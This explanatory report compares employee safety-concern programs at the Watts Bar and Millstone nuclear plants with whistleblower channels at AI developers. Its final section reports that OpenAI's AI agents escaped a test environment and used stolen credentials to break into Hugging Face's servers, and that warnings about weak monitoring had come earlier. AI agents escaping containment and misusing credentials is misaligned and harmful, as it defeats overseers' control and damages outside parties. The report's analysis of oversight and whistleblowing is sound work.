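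TVA defended itself in a February 2017 letter, saying it had repeatedly told the NRC that it believed the work environment at Watts Bar was chilled and had acknowledged management's role. It argued that calling the environment "degraded" concealed nothing, because a degraded environment was obviously not a healthy one. An outside law firm had found the advice of TVA's lawyers consistent with industry practice. TVA also objected to the consultants' evidence because armed investigators had conducted the interviews without a consistent set of questions, and some had reportedly used threats and profanity. TVA couldn't see the interview records to check the evidence.

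After the report came out, TVA's chief executive, Bill Johnson, told reporters that it didn't represent the current situation. He said of the NRC's finding, "we have never contested that fact", according to the Associated Press (2017). The article dates the interviews to 2015, but the consultants' report describes interviews that began in January 2016, so many were probably about a year old when he spoke.

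Johnson was right that TVA had accepted the NRC's finding about operations, but in May 2016 TVA had told the NRC that the problem was confined to that department. TVA's objections to the interviews are reasonable, because frightening employees makes their answers about fear less reliable. However, later evidence that didn't depend on those interviews supported the consultants. In September 2016, NRC inspectors heard from 136 employees in focus groups and interviews. The NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2016) reported that nearly half believed raising a concern could lead to retaliation, and that the weaknesses were widespread across work groups. An assessment commissioned by TVA found problems in at least four departments. In October 2016, TVA revised its root cause analysis to say that security and work management also showed signs of a chilled environment.

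The inspectors also noticed a problem that affects any ECP. Nearly everyone was willing to report a nuclear safety concern, but many wouldn't report other kinds. The examples these employees gave of other concerns included bad procedures and work orders closed before the job was finished, either of which could affect nuclear safety.

### The ECP's own staff

When the consultants' report came out, the Times Free Press' *TVA inspector general says safety culture problems remain at Watts Bar* reported that three of every four ECP workers, in a group of only four, had reservations about raising safety concerns. The figure came from the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Work Environment for Nuclear Oversight* (2016), which evaluated the department containing both quality assurance and the ECP. The inspector general's staff interviewed 45 people there in May and June 2016: 33 in quality assurance,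 all four non-managers in the ECP, and eight managers. They repeated the exercise in early 2018 for the office's *Nuclear Oversight Work Environment Follow-Up* (2018).

| Number of the four ECP staff who | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| would report a nuclear safety or quality problem | 4 | 4 |
| felt safe raising concerns | 3 | 2 |
| felt free to report a nuclear safety, technical or quality concern without fear of retaliation | 2 | 3 |
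| felt free to raise any concern without fear of retaliation | 1 | 1 |

The result depends heavily on the question asked. In 2016, three of the four did not feel free to raise any concern without fear of retaliation, but three also said they felt safe raising concerns. The consultants' report conflated the two questions in its finding that three of the four did not "feel safe" to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

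The inspector general's staff had interviewed all four people in the group, so there was no sampling error. But one person changing their mind would move the result by 25 percentage points, so the table can't show a trend. The answers also provide little information about Watts Bar specifically, because the four covered all of TVA's nuclear plants.

The number is still worrying because the program had only four employees, one at each of the three plants and one elsewhere. If three of them feared retaliation, so did the only ECP employee at two or more of the plants. A technician at one of those plants who was afraid to report a doubtful valve test would have had to confide in someone with a similar fear.

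Other answers from 2016 may explain the fear. Two of the four said that managers had overridden their concerns, two felt that somebody had influenced their work, and one had felt pressure to change a report. In quality assurance, 30 of 33 people felt they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation, so the problem seems to have been worse in the ECP.

TVA responded with training and monthly site visits by senior managers. By 2018, trust in the general manager of quality assurance had improved, but ECP staff's trust in their own manager had declined. TVA replaced the ECP staff the following year.

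### The order, the audits and how the case ended

In 2009, the NRC ordered changes at all three TVA plants after finding that TVA had demoted a Browns Ferry mechanic for raising a safety concern. One change was a process for checking that punishments didn't break the law or discourage people from speaking up. The NRC (2017) found that TVA had failed to follow this process properly at Watts Bar from November 2014 to August 2016. TVA had also wrongly indicated in its April 2016 reply that it had finished evaluating whether the order's requirements were working.

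TVA and the NRC settled the matter through mediation in June 2017. The Associated Press reported that the NRC issued a new order the next month but no violations or fines. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Order Outlines TVA Corrective Actions* (2017), TVA agreed to make changes at Watts Bar, its other two plants and its corporate offices.

The inspector general published two more audits in January 2018. One examined why the measures from 2009 had lapsed and found that TVA had neither made anyone accountable for the continuing work nor set up oversight of it, according to the Times Free Press article *Audit finds weaknesses in how TVA makes corrective actions at nuclear plants*. This helps explain how a company can complete a long list of improvements and have the same problem again a few years later. The other audit found that TVA still wasn't completing corrective actions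 adequately at Browns Ferry.

The NRC was still following the case in October 2018, when it held a public meeting on TVA's progress, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*. It isn't clear when the NRC formally closed the matter or what evidence it relied on to do so. The best public evidence of a recovery is the NRC's October 2019 inspection, which found that the work environment was continuing to improve.

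Allegation counts also fell, but they are harder to interpret. Watts Bar had 34 in 2016, the most in the country, and 16 of those came in the last four months, after TVA had made many of its changes. Johnson argued that the number showed people weren't afraid to go to the NRC, and that complaints tend to rise when construction ends and contractors lose their jobs. Both points are plausible, but willingness to go to the NRC isn't evidence of trust in the company. In 2025, TVA's three plants together had 11 allegations from on-site sources. Some of the fall may be because the construction workforce left.

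### Signs an auditor could have seen earlier

Most of the useful evidence existed before the NRC sent its letter. An auditor with access to TVA's files could have found the following:

| Available from | What happened | What an auditor could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside survey ranked Watts Bar in the industry's bottom tenth for its environment for raising concerns and bottom quarter for its ECP | Why had the plant's safety culture scores fallen since 2009? |
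| Late 2014 | In the ECP's own survey, only 66% of Watts Bar employees felt that people could raise concerns without fear | Who saw this result, and what did they do? |
| November 2014 | TVA stopped properly following the required process for checking punishments | Is there a completed review for each recent dismissal? |
| 2015 | TVA replaced its survey firm with one that wasn't a recognised nuclear safety culture assessor, then cited the new results as evidence of improvement | Can anyone compare the new scores with the old ones? |
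| October 2015 | The site vice-president had a plan to change senior managers' behaviour removed from a report on fire protection | What else changed between drafts, and why? |
| October 2015 | For its safety culture fixes, the same report relied on a 2013 plan, which relied on actions from 2012 | Did the 2012 actions work? |
| End of 2015 | Quality assurance staff hadn't audited the ECP since 2013 | Who outside the program has read its files? |

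Another sign was how many concerns went to the NRC compared with the ECP. From 2013 to mid-2016, the NRC received 34 on-site allegations about the plant's first reactor, while the ECP opened 30 formal investigations, not counting cases the NRC had referred to it. Ten years earlier, TVA's programs had closed at least three cases for every allegation to the NRC. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the older one covers all three TVA plants and includes every closed case, but the difference is large enough to investigate.

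No single sign would have proved that the program was failing. Sequoyah also ranked in the bottom quarter for its ECP and its environment for raising concerns in the 2013 survey, yet in 2016 all but one of the operators interviewed there felt free to report a nuclear safety concern. An auditor relying on the survey alone might have expected the same crisis at both plants. The changes to the fire protection report are harder to explain innocently, because people involved said that senior managers worried a finding about safety culture could stop the second reactor from being licensed.

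The consultants recommended regular independent audits of the ECP as part of quality assurance. TVA refused because employees and ECP staff had worried about quality assurance staff reading confidential files, and because people from other nuclear companies already reviewed the program every two years. The privacy concern is legitimate, but an auditor can learn a lot without opening a case file, for example by interviewing the four ECP staff privately, which would have taken a day or two.

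## Rebuilding a program under outside supervision: Millstone

At Watts Bar, TVA hired outside investigators, and its ECP then edited their report. Twenty years earlier, the NRC had guarded against such interference at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. It made the plant's owner pay for an outside oversight firm, approved the choice of firm, and had the firm report to the company and the NRC at the same time. The NRC usually lets companies design their own programs, so Millstone is a rare chance to see what outside supervision can do.

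### What was wrong with the old program

Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, part of Northeast Utilities, ran Millstone's three reactors. Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, explains why all three were shut down. Unit 1 stopped for refuelling in November 1995, and the NRC then questioned how the plant handled refuelling and cooled its spent fuel. Northeast shut down the other two in early 1996 because of problems with valves in safety systems. In June 1996 the NRC moved the plant to a watch-list category that required the commissioners to approve any restart.

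Workers had been taking complaints about safety and retaliation to the NRC since the late 1980s, at an average of 42 a year. In December 1995 the agency set up a group to review ten years of these complaints. According to the NRC's summary (1996), most of the concerns had little safety significance, but many involved potentially important problems with procedures, equipment tagging or quality assurance, and a few were significant for safety.

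The group named seven root causes. One was the company's ECP, called the Nuclear Safety Concerns Program. Most of the others involved managers, who were reluctant to admit mistakes, insensitive to employees and rarely held to account. Employees also believed that the company didn't properly discipline managers who retaliated.

The group wrote, "None of the findings of this team are new." An internal task group had reported a lack of trust between employees and managers in August 1991. An outside evaluation in May 1995 found that the old culture persisted. In January 1996 Northeast's own reviewers concluded that the program was still ineffective, partly because executives had never properly supported it. Three reviews in five years had already identified these problems, so another report alone was unlikely to change much.

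The group also criticised the NRC, whose staff had tended to treat allegations as a burden and underreact to claims of retaliation. The order that followed dealt only with the company.

### What the order required

The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's Implementation* (1996), dated 24 October, set conditions that Northeast had to meet before it restarted any reactor:

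- Within 60 days, it had to submit and start carrying out a plan for resolving employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation.
- Within 30 days, it had to propose an independent organisation to oversee the plan, which the NRC could reject.
- It had to give the overseers unrestricted access to the site and answer each of their recommendations.

The overseers needed NRC approval for their work plan and had to report at least quarterly. No one who had been directly involved in the Millstone activities under review could serve as an overseer.

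The NRC didn't want the overseers to become a second ECP. If a technician brought them a concern about a valve test, they had to encourage the technician to take it to the company or, failing that, to the NRC. They would accept the concern and forward it to the NRC only if the technician refused to do either.

The order had no end date and would keep oversight in place until Northeast demonstrated "by its performance" that it had corrected the original conditions. The NRC expected to review the need for oversight 12 to 24 months after the plan began. This was a harder test than completing a list of actions, which is what TVA later did after the letter about Watts Bar.

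### The company's plan

Northeast asked volunteers to design the new program. They included contractors, union representatives, and salaried and hourly staff. Two facilitators with experience of employee concerns helped them. The volunteers asked the rest of the workforce for ideas and reported on 22 January 1997. Their plan had more than 130 action items, which the company matched to the root causes in the order and assigned to departments.

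The new ECP handled a concern in three steps. A trained interviewer recorded it and tried to settle it informally. If that failed, staff classified it and recommended how to resolve it, and an investigator then took over. The program kept people's identities confidential even if they didn't ask it to.

The program's full-time staff grew from three or four people to about 25 by April 1998, roughly 15 of them contractors. At the 1997 rate of 199 concerns a year, that was about one person for every eight concerns.

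### Testing Little Harbor's independence

In December 1996, Northeast proposed Little Harbor Consultants as the overseer. The team leader had chaired a review team at Comanche Peak in Texas, and another member had coordinated the ECP at South Texas. Billie Garde, who later petitioned the NRC about TVA's program, was also on the team. She had often criticised the NRC's handling of retaliation complaints, so workers had some reason to believe the firm wouldn't simply approve whatever it found.

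NRC staff read the team members' résumés, checked whether they had worked on Millstone projects, and interviewed each of them at length by telephone. The NRC also asked the firm and Northeast to certify under oath that the firm and its people were financially independent of Northeast. It gave conditional approval in April 1997 and final approval that August.

The company still paid Little Harbor. To reduce the temptation to write flattering reports in the hope of more work, the contract barred Little Harbor from working at any Northeast Utilities site for 12 months after the order closed. This precaution was sensible but didn't last, as described below.

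Little Harbor judged the plant against 12 attributes of a strong safety culture. It interviewed workers from every department, 239 in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998. It graded each attribute from red to green, with three shades of yellow between, and published the grades. A grade below plain yellow meant the plant wasn't ready to restart.

Between May 1997 and April 1998, Little Harbor, Northeast and the NRC held nine public meetings near the site. By the end of March 1998, Little Harbor had made about 111 recommendations. At the start of April, it fully accepted the company's responses to 43 of them and accepted the responses to another 24 but wanted to keep watching the results. It was still evaluating the responses to 40, and the company hadn't yet answered the other four.

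An NRC team also checked the oversight itself. It found that Little Harbor hadn't been formally tracking the company's responses and that Little Harbor's first quarterly report did little more than refer to slides from the public meetings. Little Harbor corrected both problems.

### The employee panel

The volunteers who designed the plan also recommended an Employee Concerns Oversight Panel. About 16 employees from across the site, ranging from hourly workers to managers, volunteered for terms of around 16 months. The panel assessed the ECP, reviewed harassment cases and reported to the president of the nuclear business. It surveyed about 300 people every quarter and could run a quick survey after an upsetting event. Northeast required the panel's agreement before a restart.

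The panel began work in mid-1997, but most members were part-time, and it didn't function fully until October. A year later the NRC found it effective but overloaded. Northeast decided that the panel's role had been too broad, moved the surveys to another department and gave the panel a new charter in November 1998. Employees can probably judge better than an outside firm whether their colleagues are afraid, but they need time away from their ordinary jobs to do it.

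### Two mistakes and the discipline board

In July 1997, Northeast disciplined current and former training staff, and some workers alleged retaliation. That summer it also took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves, but it later decided the action was inappropriate, reversed it and took corrective steps. Little Harbor investigated both cases independently. In July it also reported that ECP staff weren't following their own manual or resolving concerns consistently, and that some employees had lost confidence in the program.

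These failures came nine months after the order, at a plant under intense scrutiny. Callan attributed them to weak processes and managers' insensitivity to how punishments would look, but he thought the company had responded promptly once it understood the problem.

One response was the Executive Review Board, which adopted its charter in December 1997. Its four voting members were the vice-president of operations and the managers responsible for personnel, contracts and the work environment. The chair of the employee panel and a company lawyer also attended. The board had to review any written reprimand, suspension, demotion, removal from duties or dismissal of an employee or contractor before it took effect. It also reviewed most contractor layoffs.

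The board handled more than 734 cases in 1998, or about 14 a week. John Carlin, the vice-president who chaired it, described one to the NRC's commissioners, according to the transcript *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight of Millstone Station's Employee Concerns* (1999). A contract manager had followed neither the contractor's procedures nor the company's when choosing which workers would leave a project. A worker could easily see such a decision as retaliation, whatever the manager intended. The board called in the director responsible and made the managers reconsider.

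Disputes continued despite the board. While an NRC team was visiting in the winter of 1997–98, Northeast moved a maintenance manager to another department, and members of his staff questioned whether the move was fair. The NRC thought the company handled this case better than the earlier ones.

### Training managers and grading them

Northeast trained supervisors and managers in retaliation law and how to respond to a concern. They had to pass an exam, and by January 1999 more than 99% had completed the training. New supervisors had to do the first part within seven days and the rest within 90.

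Employees also graded their bosses on a scale from 1 to 8, on which 4 meant "effective". The average rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.70 in June 1997 and 5.80 in November 1997. Anyone who scored below 4 had to improve. At first, the company largely let them decide how. That didn't work, so it began requiring approved action plans. In June 1998, eight of 298 leaders showed significant weaknesses, and five of them had completed their plans by the following January.

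Northeast also kept a list of "focus areas", groups in which people were unable or unwilling to raise or resolve problems. The list shrank from 33 groups in mid-1997 to nine in March 1998. But Northeast had stopped adding groups whose problems it caught early, so the NRC warned that the number might no longer be useful.

### The criteria for success

Northeast set four criteria for restarting a reactor:

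1. Employees are willing to raise concerns.
2. Managers evaluate, prioritise and resolve them effectively.
3. The ECP deals effectively with concerns that other channels haven't resolved.
4. Line managers find and fix groups where people don't feel free to speak.

It also required both the employee panel and Little Harbor to agree. These two conditions were the most useful safeguards, because a company can nearly always find some evidence that it has met criteria it wrote itself. Both had agreed by April 1998. The commissioners authorised Unit 3's restart that June, and the unit started in July.

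### What the numbers showed

Callan gave these figures for the first part of the recovery:

| | 1996 | 1997 | January–February 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns brought to the company | 96 | 199 | 47 |
| Of these, substantiated | 53 | 109 | not given |
| Allegations brought to the NRC | 71 | 74 | 10 |
| Of these, substantiated by April 1998 | 14 | 10 | not given |
| Company concerns per NRC allegation | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

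The company received twice as many concerns in 1997 as in 1996, while allegations to the NRC barely changed. Millstone had more allegations in 1997 than any other US nuclear power site. The NRC staff didn't treat this as a sign of failure, because managers were urging people to speak up and other recovering sites had shown the same pattern. The company substantiated 55% of concerns each year, so the extra concerns don't seem to have been weaker.

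Allegations fell later, and by January 1999 the NRC had been receiving fewer than one a month for six or seven months. The company's investigations also got faster, with the average age of cases under investigation falling from more than 50 days in the first half of 1998 to less than 32 in the second half, close to the company's target of 30. *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's* (Travers, 1999), the staff paper that recommended closing the order, reported no backsliding in the ECP's backlog but didn't give its size.

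The evidence on confidentiality is weaker still. Carlin showed the commissioners a graph of anonymous and confidential concerns, which he described as "relatively low" but rising. The transcript gives no percentage. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, asked why more people wanted confidentiality if they felt comfortable raising concerns. Carlin thought that people who had missed out on jobs in a reorganisation wanted privacy. A colleague added that people were moving from anonymous to confidential reports, which suggested that they trusted the program with their names. But the graph combined the two kinds of report, so it couldn't show this shift.

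Surveys in late 1998 were mostly favourable. About 96% of respondents said their supervisor was interested in hearing their safety concerns, and 91% said the company followed up promptly. In a separate survey by the employee panel, 89% said they would take a concern to their managers.

Millstone is also one of the few sites with survey results from people who have used an ECP. In April 1998, Little Harbor reported that 88% of those it contacted would use the program again, and the company put the figure at about 83% the following January. Most users seem to have been satisfied, probably more so than the people the NRC surveyed in the 1990s about its handling of their allegations, although the questions were different.

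The NRC did little to verify the surveys. Its staff told Jackson that they had talked to employees, but not to enough of them for a statistically valid result, because Little Harbor had already interviewed enough. Before the restart, they read 18 of the ECP's case files and found the investigations unbiased and the conclusions well supported, although the program had closed one case too early. In two cases they checked that the company had made the promised correction.

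### Doubts in Connecticut

In January 1999 the NRC staff recommended closing the order but conceded that the programs still had "some fragility". Unit 2 hadn't restarted, and Northeast was cutting its managers from about 126 to 58.

Local groups disagreed about the company but agreed that Little Harbor should remain available for the time being. John Markowicz of the state's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council wanted the NRC to relax the order and keep Little Harbor on call until Unit 2 was running and the reorganisation was over. Friends of a Safe Millstone, which counted about 2,000 Millstone workers and family members among its supporters, praised the company's progress but also wanted Little Harbor to stay available. A group of current employees told the commissioners that the work environment was strong and healthy.

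By then many people were angrier with the NRC than with Northeast. The agency's inspector general had just criticised how its staff handled retaliation complaints from Millstone, including complaints about the layoff of about 100 workers in January 1996. Nancy Burton, who spoke for the conservation group Fish Unlimited, said the staff had dismissed complaints for which an investigator had recommended serious penalties. She called for a congressional investigation, and her group wanted the NRC to suspend Millstone's licence.

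Burton also described a public meeting on 11 January. Two workers who had lost their jobs in the 1996 layoffs had praised Northeast's progress to the commissioners before then. At the meeting, she said, one made new allegations about Millstone, and the other, whom the company had since rehired, was furious with the NRC. Markowicz, who was also there, said that a current employee had criticised the ECP in front of company managers. He saw this as an "alarm bell", though it also suggests that at least one employee wasn't afraid to speak.

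Markowicz had the best argument for delay. He estimated from the surveys that perhaps 5% of workers were still reluctant to use the ECP. If those workers now distrusted the NRC as well, Little Harbor might be the only outsider they would talk to.

### Why the commissioners lifted the order

The commissioners voted four to one to lift the order, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999). Jeffrey Merrifield based his vote on the completed actions, the evidence of improvement since Unit 3 restarted, and the company's plans for further outside audits. Edward McGaffigan endorsed Merrifield's comments. Nils Diaz cited seven months of good performance with minimal help from Little Harbor. Greta Dicus thought Northeast should have the chance to show its commitment without an order.

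Little Harbor also supported closure. Its president, John Beck, said the firm had once suggested ending the oversight when it no longer made a difference, and that this point had come.

Jackson cast the dissenting vote. She acknowledged the improvement but objected that the staff's case depended partly on future third-party audits, which the company had only promised. She wanted the NRC to require the audits, by modifying the order or amending the licence, until it had decided on Unit 2's restart and the reorganisation was complete. This would have met most of the local groups' concerns and placed little extra burden on the company, which already planned the audits.

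The order ended on 11 March 1999, nearly two and a half years after the NRC issued it. Northeast kept Little Harbor on for periodic assessments, which meant waiving the 12-month ban on further work. The NRC staff didn't object, because they considered the firm independent and local people trusted it. Beck agreed on condition that the public and the NRC received each report at the same time as management. This condition was a reasonable substitute for the ban in this case, but if regulators routinely waive such bans, overseers will have a reason to hope for future work.

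### How long the gains lasted

The gains lasted for at least the first year. Little Harbor returned in mid-1999 and found the work environment about where it had been when the oversight ended, with some areas better and others worse, according to the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (2000). That autumn, Beck reported improvement in most areas and called the ECP "one of the best in the country", but he thought managers were leaving too many concerns to the program instead of dealing with them directly.

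In May 1999, a quality assurance inspector found poor planning and missed procedures during Unit 3's refuelling and ordered work to stop. Managers addressed the problems and resumed work within a week, but the episode extended the shutdown by two weeks. It was better evidence of change than a survey answer because it showed that someone at Millstone could now delay a reactor's return to service over a safety concern.

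Retaliation complaints to the NRC, however, rose during the job cuts of fiscal 1999. A later set of inspection slides, the NRC's *Millstone Station Employee Concerns and Safety Conscious Work Environment Inspection*, still described the environment as "generally healthy" and said that performance had held up since an inspection in October 1999. The NRC warned that further changes at the plant would need managers' attention. The largest was a planned sale, and the advisory council wanted to make sure a new owner kept what Northeast had built. These assessments are too early to show whether the program survived a change of owner.

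### What made the difference

Northeast had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because it couldn't run the reactors until the NRC was satisfied. State regulators added to the pressure by not restoring Unit 2 to the rate base, the assets on which a utility can earn a return from its customers, until it had run above 75% power for 100 hours. Before the order, NRC citations and penalties had failed to fix the problem. A company with a running plant, or a regulator that can't keep a plant closed, shouldn't expect the same result from copying Millstone's committees.

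It's also impossible to say how much each remedy contributed. In about two years, Northeast replaced its top managers, borrowed executives from other companies, expanded the ECP at least sixfold, trained its supervisors, and set up the panel and the discipline board, all under Little Harbor's oversight. Little Harbor described the resources used as extraordinary. No similar plant tried only some of these measures, so there is no case to compare with Millstone.

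The timing helps only a little in explaining why allegations to the NRC fell. They stayed high throughout 1997, when the new program, the panel and Little Harbor all started work, and fell clearly only around the time Unit 3 restarted in mid-1998. Workers may have needed a year of good treatment before they trusted the company. The end of the fight over Unit 3 and less repair work could also explain the fall.

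The records show more clearly what each check caught. Little Harbor found that the ECP was ignoring its own manual, the discipline board stopped an irregular layoff, and the NRC found that Little Harbor wasn't following up its own recommendations. Northeast's earlier reviews had also found serious problems, but the company had been free to ignore them. Under the order, it had to respond to each of Little Harbor's recommendations while its reactors were shut down.

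## Applying the model at AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have channels somewhat like an ECP, through which employees can anonymously report safety concerns to someone other than their manager. But no US agency licenses these companies, so no agency can keep a model switched off until staff trust the channel, as the NRC did with Millstone's reactors.

### What the developers have now

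OpenAI has published the most detail. Its *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, covers employees, interns and contractors. The company's Compliance team runs the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports and lets the team exchange messages with the people who file them without learning who they are.

OpenAI's policy separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns". Misconduct includes breaking the law or deliberately breaking the company's AI safety rules, and OpenAI investigates credible allegations of it. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks that the investigator has no conflict of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. The investigator reports the findings to a manager, who must agree on the outcome. OpenAI may also tell the board's audit committee if the allegation is serious. After a retaliation case closes,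 OpenAI may check on the person 30 to 45 days later. Many employee concerns programs could usefully copy this step.

An AI safety concern, such as dangerous behaviour by a model or weak monitoring, gets a review that "is not considered a formal investigation". The Compliance team and subject experts consider whether the right people made the relevant decision with enough information. The equivalent at a nuclear plant would be checking that the right engineers had approved a valve test without checking whether the test could detect a sticking valve. If the reviewers are satisfied, the review can end there. Otherwise they can take the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy commits the company to telling the person who raised the concern when the review is over, but not what it found.

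Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists three channels in its *Voluntary Commitments*: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing increasingly capable models. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI employees who raise concerns, the anonymous channel uses the outside reporting service NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Some reports could be about the officer's own decisions, and the policy has provided for those to go to members of the board. The channel covers only breaches of the scaling policy, and at the time of AIWI's review, Anthropic had not published its policies on other misconduct.

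Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct and on internal policies. Its most detailed public account is in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had technical measures to protect anonymous reporters, acknowledged reports within seven days, gave updates within 30 and reached an outcome within 90. It said that if it missed a deadline, the person who made the report could go to senior leaders, regulators or other outside parties. As described, this is stronger than OpenAI's policy. But outsiders can't compare these answers with the internal policies, and the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) concluded that Google DeepMind had no public-facing whistleblowing policy.

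All three companies and xAI told the institute that the people handling reports could investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. Most nuclear companies also called their programs independent in 1993, though the claim was not always justified. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) could not determine how independent OpenAI's Compliance team was of its lawyers, personnel department and executives, and found no appeal process.

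None of the three companies appears to publish how many reports it receives. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy about measuring the channel's performance or regularly reporting on its use to the board, employees or the public. The age of open cases and the share of users who would report again would be informative, since a count of reports alone is a poor measure of trust.

### What the law requires at the end of 2026

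The main American law is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to give certain employees an anonymous way to report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that term narrowly to mean, roughly, that a model could contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

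According to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, the company must give the person who raised the concern monthly updates on the investigation and any response, send summaries to its officers and directors every quarter, and remind employees of their rights in writing every year. The NRC doesn't require ECPs to do any of this. OpenAI's policy doesn't mention the monthly updates or quarterly summaries, according to AIWI. OpenAI must still provide them, but an employee who reads only the policy may not know to expect them.

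SB 53 makes it illegal to retaliate against these employees for reporting such dangers or violations to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority to deal with the problem. If an employee sues, both sides must meet the same standards of proof as in a nuclear worker's case. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models large developers*.

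SB 53 protects fewer people than the nuclear law does. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A California Assembly committee analysis notes that legislators removed contractors from the protections and cut the law's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Excluding contractors matters because a contractor who tests models for dangerous answers could see a problem before any permanent employee does.

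No federal law is designed for AI employees. Congress had not passed the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act when AIWI wrote in January 2026, and it doesn't appear to have done so since. AIWI also warns about *Digital Realty*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that a federal law against retaliation in finance doesn't protect people who report only to their employer and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nuclear workers in Texas had the same problem after the *Brown & Root* decision.

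The European Union's general whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Since 2 August 2026, it has also covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. Workers may go straight to the authorities. According to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy, the directive protects disclosures to the media or a civil society group only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. OpenAI applies these terms only in EU countries where it has 50 or more employees, so they don't cover its staff in San Francisco.

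### The channels compared with an ECP

| Feature | ECP at a US reactor operator | Channels at the three AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Varies; some programs report to a senior executive who doesn't run plants | Compliance team at OpenAI; scaling officer at Anthropic for breaches of its scaling policy; no public policy at Google DeepMind |
| Intake | Office visits, telephone, hotlines and often exit interviews; confidential or anonymous | Managers, staff departments and hotlines; anonymous reporting at all three |
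| Feedback | Customary, but the NRC sets no deadline | Monthly updates under California law for covered reports; within three months in the EU |
| Outside audit | NRC inspectors review program records every two years | No routine government inspection of the channel |
| Regulator to turn to | NRC, with resident inspectors at reactor sites and power to order a shutdown | California's Attorney General or EU authorities, with no resident inspectors |
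| Retaliation law | Federal law that covers internal reports and contractors' employees | California law for some employees; the EU directive; no federal law specific to AI |

The companies' channels most resemble ECPs in how they take reports, and differ most in what happens when an employee thinks the company's answer is wrong.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident it revealed that July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's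 technical contact.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company said it had found a pattern of violations but didn't give specifics, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to Hugging Face or to communication with METR.

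More details emerged later that month. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). The company suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

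Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They believed they had never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way, and Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

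In Wang's case, by contrast, OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that the IT department failed to remove the access when she later asked, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it had dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter also mentions rumours that the three had shared a memo meant for the board. They said nobody had raised that allegation with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

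The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. OpenAI's January policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct, so at least some of the rules were written down. But it doesn't cover how a researcher should work with an outside evaluator the company has invited in. Someone could have broken a written rule while doing what their team normally did. The public evidence doesn't show whether that happened, or whether the safety work influenced OpenAI's decision.

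OpenAI had also been warned earlier, according to a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. As Constantin reports, they also wrote that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers based this on reporting by the *New York Times*. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the breach, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that the employees had raised a real problem, though a test run in hindsight doesn't prove that better monitoring would have stopped the breach.

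### Which ECP features would have mattered

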